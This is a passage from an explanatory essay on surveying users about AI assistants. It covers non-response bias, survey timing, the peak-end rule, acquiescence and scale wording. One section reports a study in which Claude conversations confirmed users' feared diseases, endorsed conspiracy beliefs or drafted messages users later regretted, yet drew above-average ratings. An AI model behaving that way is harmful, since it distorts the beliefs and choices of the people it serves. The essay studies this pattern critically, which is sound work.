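We can learn almost nothing about the product from a range this wide, but it shows how much of any narrower figure comes from assumption. To claim that 82% of everyone who signed up endorses the assistant, the company has to assume that the 915 people who didn't answer endorse it at the same rate as the 85 who did. In fact, 430 of the 915, or 47%, would have said yes. A more modest assumption is that between 30% and 80% of them would have said yes. That gives a range of 34% to 80% for everyone who signed up, and critics can dispute the 30% and the 80% directly.

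Better still, the company could collect some of the missing answers, as it could with the leavers. If it kept phoning and emailing a random 100 of the 415 silent current users until nearly all had replied, about 67 would say yes. Combining their answers with the original 85 would give an estimate close to the true 70% for current users.

### What silence usually means

Some of the best evidence about people who don't answer comes from online marketplaces, where nearly all ratings are good. In a 2015 study of eBay, the economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis treated missing feedback as a bad sign. They divided each seller's positive ratings by total sales, instead of by ratings received as the usual score does. A seller with 60 positive ratings and no negative ones from 100 sales would score 60% on their measure and 100% on the usual one. Buyers who bought from sellers with low scores on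 the new measure were less likely to return to eBay, which suggests that some buyers who left no feedback had been disappointed.

For the invented group, the same calculation gives 70 yeses out of 500 invitations, or 14%. This is not a useful estimate of endorsement, because many contented people also ignore surveys. It could still help a company compare two versions of an assistant. If 82% of respondents endorse each version but far fewer people respond with the new one, the company should investigate why.

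Airbnb tested the effect of rewarding guests who hadn't left a review for writing one. Fradkin and Holtz (2021) analysed the experiment in *More Reviews May Not Help*. It ran from 2014 to 2016 and covered about 655,000 properties that had no reviews yet. If a guest hadn't left a review within about eight or nine days of checking out, Airbnb emailed a reminder. For a randomly chosen half of the properties, the email also offered a $25 coupon for leaving a review.

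The coupon raised the share of these guests who left a review from 24% to 37%, and the average rating fell from 4.48 to 4.41 stars. The drop is small partly because both averages include guests who would have left a review without being paid. The added reviews averaged about 4.3 stars. Just under half were five-star reviews, and only about 4% had one or two stars, so the guests whom the coupon persuaded were mostly satisfied or lukewarm rather than angry.

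However, 63% of guests offered the coupon didn't leave a review. Their stays had led to customer service complaints more often than the reviewed stays had. The coupon therefore reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and many of the worst experiences went unreviewed. Fradkin and Holtz could tell only because Airbnb recorded complaints separately.

The coupon may help explain who stayed silent. Guests could spend it only on another Airbnb stay costing at least $75, so it was worth little to anyone who had decided never to use Airbnb again. An AI company that rewards survey answers with a free month of its assistant would have the same problem, so cash would be a better reward.

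Payment may also bias ratings when the company that pays is the one being rated. Fradkin and Holtz cite earlier research in which buyers may respond to a seller's rebate with a kinder review. This is less likely in the Airbnb experiment, because the website paid guests to rate somebody else's property. An AI company that pays users to judge its own assistant doesn't have that separation.

### When unhappier people volunteer

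Non-response doesn't always make a product look better than it is. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and asked them to donate their chat histories through a browser extension that let them remove sensitive passages first. Only 237 (21%) donated.

The supplement to the published version compares donors with everyone else. Other things being equal, people were more likely to donate if they had used chatbots for longer, confided in them more or were single. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate. (The supplement contradicts itself about intensity of use. Its statistical table links more intensive use to a lower chance of donating, while the accompanying text describes donors as more intensive users.)

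In the survey, 12% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, and 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". Among the donors, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Part of the gap arises because a single such conversation counts and because people may play down their use in a survey. But people who confide more in chatbots were more likely to donate their chats, so the donated conversations probably make Character.AI look more intimate than it is for most users. They may also make its users look less happy than they are.

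To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues used the Heckman method described in the previous section. Their model predicts who would donate from length of use, gender, age and relationship status. It leaves out well-being and willingness to confide, two of the traits that distinguished donors from non-donors, so it can correct for them only indirectly.

Donating private chats is a much bigger request than clicking a button, and it may attract different people. Someone who is struggling may want researchers to see their conversations, while a contented user may see no reason to share them. A ten-second pop-up could attract mostly people in a good mood. Researchers therefore have to check the direction of the bias separately for each kind of request, including Anthropic's interviews with its users, which a later section covers.

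### OpenAI's pop-up survey

In November 2024, OpenAI used a pop-up to ask ChatGPT users about their relationship with the assistant. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,076 responses. The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, were mainly interested in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people hold spoken conversations with ChatGPT in real time. They expected speaking to encourage more emotional use than typing.

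The researchers surveyed two groups. "Power users" had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice feature, by number of messages, on at least one day. Once someone qualified, they stayed in the group for the rest of the study. "Control users" were a random sample of everyone who used the feature. Power users gave 1,743 responses and control users gave 2,333.

The survey had 11 items. For ten of them, people chose from five options between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree":

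- They enjoy casual conversations with ChatGPT.
- They can rely on it for useful tasks or for finding things out.
- It has helped them cope with difficult emotional situations.
- It shows human-like sensitivity.
- Talking to it is more comfortable than talking to people face to face.
- They would be upset to lose access to it for a while.
- They would be upset if its voice changed significantly.
- They would be upset if its "personality" changed significantly.
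- They consider it a friend.
- They can tell it things they don't feel comfortable telling other people.

The last item asked whether using ChatGPT had increased, decreased or not changed respondents' desire to interact with other people. None of the 11 items asked whether using ChatGPT was good for them, so the survey didn't measure endorsement. But it used the channel a company would probably use to measure endorsement.

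The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than face-to-face conversation and to expect to be upset if it changed. Only a minority of either group called it a friend or preferred it to talking face to face. Control users were slightly more likely to rely on it to find things out and to enjoy casual conversation with it.

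Phang and colleagues acknowledge that their survey pop-up appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on mobile devices. Voice users therefore saw the survey only if they also used the website. Someone who talked to ChatGPT on their phone for three hours every night but never visited the website could have been among the heaviest users without seeing a question. If people like this are the most attached to the assistant, the survey missed many of the users it was most meant to study.

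The conversation data offer some support for this worry. The researchers ran automated classifiers on both groups' voice conversations and found more emotional content among power users on every measure. On some measures, such as ChatGPT calling the user by a pet name, the rate was more than twice as high. Yet the survey found only small differences between the groups. Perhaps the power users who also visit the website are more like ordinary users than other power users are. But people may also describe themselves in more ordinary terms than their conversations suggest, so the mismatch doesn't prove that coverage caused it.

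The paper also warns that people chose whether to answer, and gives this as one reason for running a randomised trial as well, which a later section describes. But it doesn't report how many people saw the pop-up, so outsiders can't calculate the response rate or the worst-case bounds.

According to the paper, about 6,000 power users had more than 80% of their conversations in English, and around 400 of them completed the survey, which gives a rough response rate of 7%. Some of the 6,000 may have joined the group after the survey closed or never visited the website, so the response rate among people who saw the pop-up was probably higher. If 7% is close to the share of this group whose views were recorded, the worst-case bounds for any yes-or-no question would be about 93 percentage points apart.

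OpenAI could narrow the uncertainty because it also holds usage records for people who ignored the survey. It could check whether they used ChatGPT less than respondents did, had more emotional conversations, or stopped using it soon afterwards. A large difference would suggest bias. No difference would be less conclusive, since two people with identical usage can disagree about whether it is good for them.

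## When the question is asked

The survey of the invented group produced 85 honest answers, 70 yeses and 15 noes. If the company had asked the same people the same question at another time, some might have answered differently and been just as honest.

The company makes three separate decisions about timing. It picks a moment within a session, such as the middle of a task or the minute after one succeeds. It picks a stage in the person's history with the product, such as the first day or the third year. It also decides how long to wait after a piece of use, which determines how much the person knows about the consequences. Getting one of these right doesn't fix the others. A student who has used an assistant for six months is at a sensible stage to judge it. But if a pop-up appears just after the assistant has finished their homework, the timing favors a good rating, and the exam that will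 show whether they learned anything is still weeks away.

### Prompts that follow a success

Software can often detect when something has gone well, for example when the user types "thank you, that's perfect" or copies the code and moves on. A survey shown at such a point is event-triggered, and it samples each user's good moments.

Guidance for app developers recommends this timing for public ratings. Apple's *Requesting App Store reviews* advises developers not to interrupt people and suggests asking when someone has successfully completed a sequence of events. Apple's sample app waits until someone has finished a three-step process at least four times and then paused on the final screen for a few seconds. Replit, which makes app-building tools, tells developers to ask "after a win" and says timing matters more than frequency.

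Apple's reasons are courtesy and better feedback, and both are good reasons, since a person interrupted mid-task may rate the app lower out of annoyance. But under the same rule, users are never asked after a task fails. AI companies may time their own surveys differently from app store ratings, though a product team that follows the usual advice will introduce this bias unintentionally.

To see how large the bias can be, suppose that a share p of a user's exchanges go well. After a good exchange the user says yes to the endorsement question with probability g, and after a bad one with probability b. A survey at random moments gets a yes with probability p × g + (1 − p) × b, while a survey that follows only good exchanges gets one with probability g. The difference is:

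bias from asking after good exchanges = (1 − p) × (g − b)

Asking only after good exchanges inflates the rate of yes answers by the share of exchanges that go badly, multiplied by the difference between how often the user says yes after good exchanges and after bad ones. That difference is zero for someone with a settled opinion, who gives the same answer whenever they are asked. Someone who says yes after every good exchange and no after every bad one, and for whom 60% of exchanges go well, would say yes 60% of the time if asked at random moments and every time if asked only after good exchanges.

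Suppose the company asks the same 85 people in the invented group its question just after a pleasant exchange. The 70 endorsers still say yes. Of the other 15, 10 have made up their minds and say no, but 5 have had mixed experiences and say yes because they have just received a good answer. The company now has 75 yeses out of 85 and reports 88% endorsement instead of 82%, even though those five people would still not endorse their use on reflection.

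Psychologists use an alternative called experience sampling, in which they signal people at random times and ask how things are going. If half of all exchanges please the five waverers, two or three of them would say yes at a random moment, and the company would report about 85%. That removes only half of the error, although the figure would fall further if some endorsers were asked after a bad exchange and said no. The company also has to choose a person at random first, and then a random moment from that person's use. If it picks moments at random from all use, someone who talks to the assistant for three hours a day is 18 times as likely to appear as someone who uses it for ten minutes.

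With a fixed delay, users get the question a set time after a randomly chosen session, however the session went. The timing of an email sent a week later no longer depends on the last exchange, so the five waverers can weigh the bad sessions along with the good. If they then say no, the figure returns to 82%. But people forget details within a week.

Event triggers also affect who is asked. Anyone who gives up on Apple's sample app after three completed processes never sees the request. Gruber (2026), a writer on Apple products, quotes the company's advice to wait at least a week or two between requests and to ask again after people have shown "additional engagement", which leaves out people who have stopped using the app. He adds that users can turn off rating requests from all their apps. The change from 82% to 88% doesn't reflect any of these exclusions, because both figures cover the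 same 85 respondents.

Asking very early captures people who later leave, but users may answer before they have really used the product. According to RevenueCat, some apps collected thousands of five-star ratings during their introductory screens, before users had done anything meaningful, and Apple now rejects apps that do this. First impressions can mislead even after real use. In the four-week British trial by Kirk and colleagues, much of the extra appeal of friendlier chatbots had disappeared by the twentieth session.

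### Chocolate, cookies and sunshine

It may seem unlikely that one pleasant exchange could change the answers of 5 dissatisfied people out of 15. University teachers have run the closest experiments to this, using sweets.

In 2007, the psychologists Robert Youmans and Benjamin Jee used large lecture courses in which one professor taught all the students and the same assistant led two discussion sections. The Daily Northwestern (2007) reports that they handed out miniature chocolate bars on the day students evaluated the professor. About 100 students took part. *Surprise! Students Like Teachers That Give Them Candy* (Leigh, 2007) gives the average ratings as 4.1 out of 5 with chocolate and 3.85 without.

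*Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching* (Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial in an emergency medicine course. The researchers divided 118 medical students into 20 groups and gave half of the groups chocolate cookies during the session. All groups had the same teachers and course material. Students in the cookie groups rated the teachers 0.68 standard deviations higher and the course as a whole 0.51 higher.

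The invented example looks conservative compared with these effects. If opinions among the 85 respondents follow a bell curve, with the 15 noes at the bottom, raising everyone's opinion by about a quarter of a standard deviation would turn 5 of the noes into yeses. The cookies' effect on the overall course rating was about twice as large.

However, both experiments were small, and they don't show why the ratings rose. The students may have been in a better mood or grateful to whoever brought the food. In the second experiment, the cookies were there throughout the session, so the session itself may have been nicer.

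In an older and more famous paper, *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore claimed that even pleasures unrelated to the thing being judged can shift an evaluation. In one of their two experiments, an interviewer telephoned 84 people either on the first sunny spring days after a long grey spell or on rainy days, and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days, but only if the interviewer had not drawn their attention to the weather. Schwarz and Clore proposed that people consult their mood when they judge their lives, but discount it when they notice its cause. *Weather Matters; Climate Doesn’t* cites similar experiments from the 1980s, in which finding a dime on a photocopier or receiving a chocolate bar raised people's reported well-being.

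The weather effect has fared badly in larger samples. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), in *Subjective wellbeing*, matched weather records to a survey that follows Australian households over time. Data Colada, a blog that checks behavioural research, puts the effect in these 90,000 observations at basically zero. Feddersen and colleagues themselves report robust evidence that day-to-day weather matters. The two readings are compatible, because a sample that large can detect an effect too small to be of practical importance. In 2013, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless reached a similar result with more than a million Americans. Most weather conditions had no detectable link with life satisfaction, and the few links they found were tiny. (The 1983 study did compare unusually welcome sunshine with long spells of rain, a sharper contrast than most days offer.)

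Experiments that change people's mood directly also give little support to the general claim. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, researchers put people into a good or bad mood and then asked about their work, health and personality. Mood made little or no difference to most answers. Job satisfaction was a possible exception, but with so many comparisons, one or two could stand out by chance.

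So a company probably needn't worry about surveying its users on a sunny day. A good exchange with the assistant is more likely to affect their answers, because it is recent, favourable evidence about the assistant itself. An undecided user who has just received a useful answer can easily remember why the assistant is worth having, but may have to work harder to recall the times it let them down.

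### What people remember of a session

A company could avoid favouring successes by asking at the end of every session. The answers would then depend on how people remember the session, which can differ from how it felt at the time.

According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense and final moments, and give little weight to how long it lasted. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes one of the founding experiments. People held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. On another occasion they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt, but less. When they had to choose which to repeat, most chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

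The rule also applied to experiences other than pain. In a 1993 experiment recounted in *From Experience to Memory*, people watched short, plotless film clips, some pleasant and some unpleasant, and moved a slider to record how they felt from moment to moment. The most extreme reading and the final readings best predicted how they later rated the whole clip. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled 174 results from studies of the rule. The peak and end had a correlation of 0.58 with overall ratings, while duration had practically no effect.

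Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, tried this on a commercial vocabulary app. They had 56 Chinese students learn eight English words each, which took about three minutes. They added more colour and friendly cartoon-like graphics to the page students saw when they completed the words, to the final check-in page, to both or to neither. Either change made students remember the whole session as more pleasant. Students who saw both also recalled more words than those who saw neither, but neither change alone significantly improved learning. With only 14 students per group, the effect sizes are uncertain. Still, the experiment suggests that a company could raise its end-of-session ratings by redesigning the last screen.

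For an assistant, neglect of duration may be the more serious problem. The Reddit writer who talked to bots until the early morning may have enjoyed both the best moment and the last one. The problem with those nights was largely their length, which a rating that ignores duration would miss.

How far the rule applies to ordinary use is less certain. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews its limits. The classic demonstrations involve intense and mostly unpleasant experiences. When people look back on ordinary days or holidays, their average feeling often predicts their judgement better than the peak or end does. Peaks and ends also lose influence sometime between three and seven weeks afterwards, as people rely less on the episode and more on their general knowledge of it. Duration matters more when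 something draws attention to it.

Li and colleagues surveyed 324 hospital patients, typically about four minutes after a consultation. Trust in the doctor correlated only slightly more with ratings of the end of the visit (0.86) than with ratings of the consultation process (0.84) or its high points (0.83). On this evidence, the last exchange probably has little special influence on how someone rates an hour of spreadsheet work, and more on how they rate a conversation about a break-up.

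### Conversations that users liked and may regret

Asking users later gives the consequences of a conversation time to appear. As the first section described, a January 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users rated potentially harmful conversations above average, but not after they had acted against their own values. The strength of this evidence depends on the study's method.

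A transcript seldom shows whether a conversation has distorted someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions, so the researchers mostly measured the conversation's potential to distort them, which they call disempowerment potential. If a user lists vague symptoms and Claude confirms the rare disease they fear, the conversation has a high potential to distort beliefs. Claude could displace a user's value judgements by declaring their partner toxic, or their actions by writing every message they send to that partner.

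A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions. Its grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, a fairly forgiving test on a four-level scale. In 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, Anthropic found severe potential to distort beliefs in about 1 in 1,300, value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and actions in 1 in 6,000. The rates were much higher in conversations about relationships than in conversations about software.

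The ratings came from a separate collection of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. The baseline was the overall rate of positive ratings, 79.8%. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher rate in all three categories, and the pattern was consistent across topics.

The researchers then looked for signs that the potential had become real. For actions, a typical case was a user who sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". For beliefs, cases included users who adopted a conspiracy theory and then confronted the supposed conspirators, ended relationships or filed documents. Most of these users still held the belief, and this was the only category in which ratings stayed above the baseline.

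Anthropic presents the contrast as a gap between how users see such conversations in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. That is plausible, but the data compare conversations that users regretted with other conversations that they merely enjoyed. Nobody asked the same user twice, so this is weaker evidence than a before-and-after comparison of the same people. Regret was also one of the signs the classifier used to identify harmful actions, so low ratings in that category partly result from the method. This objection doesn't apply to the false beliefs, which the classifier could identify without any sign of regret.

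Timing may also distort the comparison with the baseline. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 73% in December 2024 to about 84% in late 2025, and potentially disempowering conversations became more common over the same period. These conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall, which could account for up to about 4 points of any lead over a baseline that covers the whole period.

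The users counted as regretful are also probably only a fraction of those with regrets. To be counted, someone had to return to the same conversation and tell Claude that its advice had gone wrong. The count therefore misses anyone who sent a disastrous message and never opened the chat again.

Waiting isn't always enough, because users can hold false beliefs. A delay makes a rating more accurate only if the user finds out what happened in the meantime. Someone who ended a friendship over an imaginary plot may endorse the assistant just as warmly a year later if they still believe the plot was real.

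### In defence of the immediate rating

One could argue instead that an immediate rating is the most accurate record of an experience, because memory drops most of what happened and overweights a few moments. In the cold-water experiment, a second-by-second record would have correctly shown that the longer trial involved more pain, but memory misled people into choosing it. On this view, a survey six months later measures the account of the experience that the user has since settled on.

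To find out what an assistant is like to use, a company should ask users at the time, preferably at random moments. People can say straight away whether a reply was clear and answered their question, whether the voice was irritating, and whether they enjoyed the conversation. A month later they will have forgotten most of it. A thumbs-up button doesn't sample moments at random, because the user chooses when to press it, and Anthropic warns that people tend to rate conversations that were notably helpful or notably bad.

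But an endorsement question covers more than the experience. Someone can accurately report that they liked a draft resignation letter without knowing whether they should have sent it, because the facts that would settle that don't exist yet.

A later judgement can take more information into account, but the user may misread that information. People may judge advice by how things turned out, even when luck decided the outcome. A user may blame an assistant for a break-up that was coming anyway, or credit it with a promotion they would have got regardless. People also justify choices they can't undo.

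### How long to wait

The right delay depends on when the consequences of a particular use become visible. These are rough guesses for some common uses:

| Use of the assistant | When the user can usually judge it | What an immediate rating could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a spreadsheet formula | Within minutes | Perhaps a hidden error |
| Planning a holiday | After the trip | Closed museums and missed connections |
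| Studying for an exam | When the results arrive | Whether the student learned the material |
| Drafting a difficult message to a partner | Days or weeks later | The partner's reaction and the user's own regret |
| Handing over part of a skilled job | Months or years later | Skills that fade without practice |
| Talking to a companion every night | Months later | Lost sleep and neglected friendships |

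A survey one week after use would come too late to ask about the formula, which the user has forgotten by then, and too early to ask about the companion. One person may use the same assistant for all six, so no single delay can suit even one user. A company could instead ask about particular tasks after delays that suit them, and ask everyone who signed up the general endorsement question at fixed times, such as one, six and twelve months after joining.

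Long delays make answers harder to collect and interpret. After six months, half the people in the invented group have stopped using the assistant, so the company would have to reach them by email or accept the survivorship bias. The assistant may also have changed by then, so some of the answers would be about a model the company no longer offers.

The company should also fix its timetable before it sees any results, much as the national survey of US hospital patients has a set window for contacting them. Otherwise it could try several delays and publish the highest result.

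## How the question and the scale are worded

So far the invented company has asked everyone one question, whether using the assistant is good for them. Real companies ask many others, and questions that sound alike can measure different things. The table shows how two users from earlier sections might truthfully answer four of these questions. One is the Reddit writer who talked to bots all night, and the other is the person who stopped using an assistant after passing a citizenship test.

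| Question | What it mainly measures | The all-night chatter | The test-taker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you enjoy this? | Momentary satisfaction | Yes | No |
| Was this helpful? | Usefulness for the task at hand | Perhaps | Yes |
| Will you come back? | Expected retention | Yes | No |
| Are you glad, looking back, that you spent the time this way? | Endorsement | No | Yes |

Only the last question comes close to measuring endorsement, but it is about time, so it may miss other harms, such as lost skills.

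Wording affects the answers even of technical people responding at length. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers about AI tools. Their median answer was three times when asked how much faster AI made their tasks, but between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on which of three wordings they saw, when asked how much more valuable it made their work. METR had expected a gap, because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use it to make an interactive dashboard that would have taken days to build by hand but hardly matters to the project. METR also suspects that people often think about speed when asked about value, in which case a vague question about productivity would produce the higher number.

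### A question about coming back

In *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta compared three survey questions on a feed of recommended videos. Each question appeared straight after a randomly chosen video, whether the person had watched it or skipped it, and drew between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers. One asked "Was this video worth your time?" and another asked how well the video matched the person's interests. The third, a new question designed to predict whether people return, asked how likely or unlikely they were to "return to [Platform] to view more posts like this".

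The researchers had sensible reasons for adding the question. Clicks and likes are noisy, people don't always want more of what they click on, and a platform knows little about people who rarely click. They also wrote the question carefully, with as many negative options as positive ones and a neutral one in the middle.

A model that used only information such as past activity predicted with 78% accuracy whether someone would return the next day. Adding answers to the new question raised accuracy to 83%, while adding answers to either of the other two questions made no significant difference. Meta then trained a second model to predict how people would answer the new question, and used its predictions to move videos up or down the feed. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reported content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%.

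The feed probably became slightly better at avoiding videos that people disliked. Bakhshi and colleagues argue that optimising for this question aligns users' experience with the platform's growth. They acknowledge that their results cover only a short period and don't establish longer-run value to users.

The question that failed, "worth your time", is relevant to measuring endorsement. Answers to it correlated with answers to the new question (0.63) but didn't help predict who came back. A company that keeps only the questions that predict retention may discard ones that measure something else about its users. People who return out of habit, compulsion or lack of alternatives, as in earlier research cited by *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024), could all truthfully answer "very likely".

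### Agreeing, and being led to agree

Some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content. This tendency, called acquiescence, may come from politeness, having no firm view or clicking without reading.

YouGov, a polling company, tested the effect of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, by randomly dividing respondents to a British survey into three groups. It asked the first group whether they agreed that the government was not doing enough to help Ukraine, and 22% did. The second group got the same question with "or disagree" added, which made no real difference (24%). The third group chose between "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", and only 17% said "too little". Acquiescence may not explain the whole gap of 5 to 7 points, because the third version also offered a comfortable middle answer.

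One-sided statements had a much larger effect. In a second experiment, YouGov asked whether the UK should leave the European Convention on Human Rights. When the question was neutral, 20% wanted to leave and 48% wanted to stay. But 38% agreed with a statement that the country should leave to control its borders better, and in another group 61% agreed that it should stay so that everyone's rights had strict protection. YouGov says the average person has no strong opinion about the convention. Many people may be just as undecided about whether an assistant is good for them. A statement such as "The assistant saves me time, so using it is good for me" includes a reason to agree but none to disagree. An introduction about how hard the company works to improve users' lives could have the same effect.

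Acquiescence also inflates agreement with unflattering statements. In OpenAI's pop-up survey of ChatGPT users, agreeing with any of the ten agree-or-disagree items meant reporting more reliance on the assistant or a warmer attitude to it. Acquiescence would therefore have made users look more attached than they were.

A company can estimate the bias towards agreeing by giving a random half of its users the opposite statement. Suppose 60% of one half agree that "My use of the assistant is good for me", while 50% of the other half agree that "My use of the assistant is not good for me" and the rest disagree. Measured endorsement is then 60% with the first wording and 50% with the second. If the bias is equally strong in both halves, true endorsement is halfway between them, at 55%.

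Careless respondents can distort the results even when a survey uses opposite versions of yes-or-no questions. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* re-examines a series of experiments with this design and traces one puzzling pattern to inattentive and fraudulent respondents. Attention checks alone did not fully solve the problem.

The other remedy is to replace agree-disagree scales with answers that fit the question, such as "very good" to "very bad". *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) cites more than five decades of research on acquiescence as a possible reason to do this. In research described in University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales*, people rated how well a statement described them instead of how much they agreed with it. On half of the positively worded items,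 such as "I consider myself a leader", average scores were measurably lower, and the answers were more varied.

### Three headlines from one set of answers

After collecting the answers, the company still has to decide which of them count as endorsement. Suppose 100 users respond to "My use of the assistant is good for me" like this:

| Strongly disagree | Disagree | Neither | Agree | Strongly agree |
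|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 15 |

The company could accurately report any of three figures:

- 40% agree (25 + 15).
- 57% of those with an opinion agree (40 of the 70 who didn't choose "neither").
- 70% do not disagree (everyone except the 30 who did).

The three figures differ in how they treat the 30 people in the middle. The first counts them as not endorsing, the second leaves them out, and the third counts them as endorsing. These people haven't said that their use is good for them, so 40% is the right figure for endorsement.

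Averages can also mislead. The mean here is 3.15 out of 5, which a company might present as a score of 63%. But the same calculation would give 60% if all 100 people had answered "neither", and 20% if they had all strongly disagreed.

Leaving out neutral answers is reasonable for some purposes. Meta did it when training the model that predicts answers to its question about returning, because neutral answers made the model less accurate. But readers of a published percentage will assume it includes everyone who answered.

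The answer options can also leave out part of what people think. Meta's "worth your time" scale ran from "completely" to "not at all". That is fine for a short video, where the worst result is usually a wasted minute. But on a survey about an assistant, "not at all" would cover both a user who wasted an evening and one who followed bad advice and lost a friend.

The order of the options usually matters less. Pew Research Center (2019) found that across 21 surveys, option order shifted results by an average of 3 percentage points when people ticked all the items that applied, and by an average of 0 when they had to answer for each item.

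### What people say and the score they give

People may describe an assistant as mediocre and still give it nearly the highest rating. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person chatted for 10 to 15 minutes with one of six AI models, chosen at random. CLUE-Interviewer, an automated interviewer running on GPT-4o, then asked what they thought of the chatbot and had them rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Another model scored their answers as 1 (bad), 2 (mediocre) or 3 (good).

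Over 1,206 sessions, people's general comments scored an average of 1.97 out of 3, while their ratings averaged 4.58 out of 5. Converted to a 0-to-100 scale, the comments average just under 50 and the ratings about 90. The two were only weakly correlated. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 had the best scores for general comments and the lowest ratings, although most of the differences between models were small.

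Liu and colleagues trust the comments more, because people vary in how generously they rate and may not think much about the number. That is probably right, but the comment scores are only one model's reading of short replies, and a contented person who types "it was fine" could easily get a mediocre score. Comments on whether the chatbot had understood the request averaged 2.60 out of 3, much closer to the ratings.

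The interview may also have pushed the ratings up. In a sample transcript the researchers published, the interviewer asks whether the chatbot understood the user, then whether it met their needs, then whether its information was coherent, factual and relevant. The user answers positively throughout. The interviewer says it is glad the information was helpful and accurate, and only then asks for a rating, which is 4.5. The user has by then praised the chatbot several times and heard the praise repeated, so a 3 would be awkward to give. This user seemed happy from the start and might have given a 4.5 anyway. Asking a random half of the participants for the rating first would show how much the order matters.

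### A scale on which 2 means no change

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) uses interviews with 80,508 Claude users. Claude read what they had said and rated their productivity gains from 1 to 7, without the users being asked for a score. A 1 meant less productive, a 2 meant no change, and 3 to 7 meant progressively larger gains. Someone who had finished a four-hour job in half the time got a 5. The mean was 5.1, which the company describes as "substantially more productive".

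The scale has one level for losses and five for gains. If AI halves the time one person's work takes and doubles another's, they score 5 and 1, and their average of 3 counts as a gain. This had little effect on the mean, because only 3% of respondents reported a negative or neutral effect. With five levels for losses too, the mean would be at most about 0.2 lower. The scale may even make the result look smaller than it is. Elsewhere in the same analysis, Anthropic coded changes in speed on a 1–7 scale where 4 meant no change, and a reader who assumes that 4 is neutral here too will take the mean of 5.1 for a modest gain.

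A bigger problem is that 42% of respondents gave no clear indication either way, so Claude had nothing to score. About 55% of all respondents described a gain, which is about 95% of those who could be scored. If everyone in the unclear group had experienced no change, the mean would be 3.8 instead of 5.1. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since some of them may have become more productive and not mentioned it.

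Anthropic acknowledges that the respondents were active users with personal accounts who had chosen to take part, and so may have been more likely than average to report gains. It adds that Claude may have drawn wrong conclusions from what people happened to mention, and that the findings should be checked with direct survey questions.

The flyingpenguin blog post *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for having its own product run and score the interviews, with no outside economist reviewing the work. It also quotes a footnote in which Anthropic says its first version of the scale "yielded almost entirely 6s and 7s". Anthropic then redefined the levels, which the blogger sees as a way of hiding that nearly everyone had scored at the top.

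The objection about independence is fair, though the post also alleges deliberate deception on only circumstantial evidence. Redefining the scale is easier to defend, because Anthropic wanted to compare occupations, which is impossible if almost everyone has the same score. But the score of 5.1 therefore depends on how the company defined each level, so it isn't comparable with a score from another 1–7 scale.

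The Decoder's *Claude survey* raises the separate concern that nobody checked the quality of the users' work. One respondent without a technical background claimed to be a full-stack developer now, and the analysis counts such claims without verifying them.

In the follow-up survey that began in April 2026, Anthropic asked people directly about their experience. 86% reported gains in speed and 82% in scope, meaning they could do new kinds of work. In the interviews, among people who mentioned productivity, only 40% emphasised speed and 48% scope. The two groups of users were different, but the format probably explains much of the gap. People readily confirm a benefit when asked about it, even if they wouldn't have brought it up themselves.

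### Writing a balanced question

A balanced endorsement question names the judgement it wants, the use it covers and the period. It mentions the unfavourable answer as well as the favourable one and gives no reasons for either. It offers equal numbers of positive and negative options, with room for people whose experience is mixed or who don't know. It also comes before any questions about particular benefits. For example:

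> Thinking about the past three months, has your use of [assistant] been good for you overall, bad for you overall, or neither?
>
> Very good / Fairly good / Neither, or about equally good and bad / Fairly bad / Very bad / Don't know

A random half of the respondents should see "bad for you" first, with the five rated options in reverse order. Before seeing any answers, the company should commit to counting only "very good" and "fairly good" as endorsement and to keeping "don't know" answers in the total. It should also publish how many people chose each option. If it tries several wordings and keeps the one that scores best, it is gaming the result, as the next section explains.

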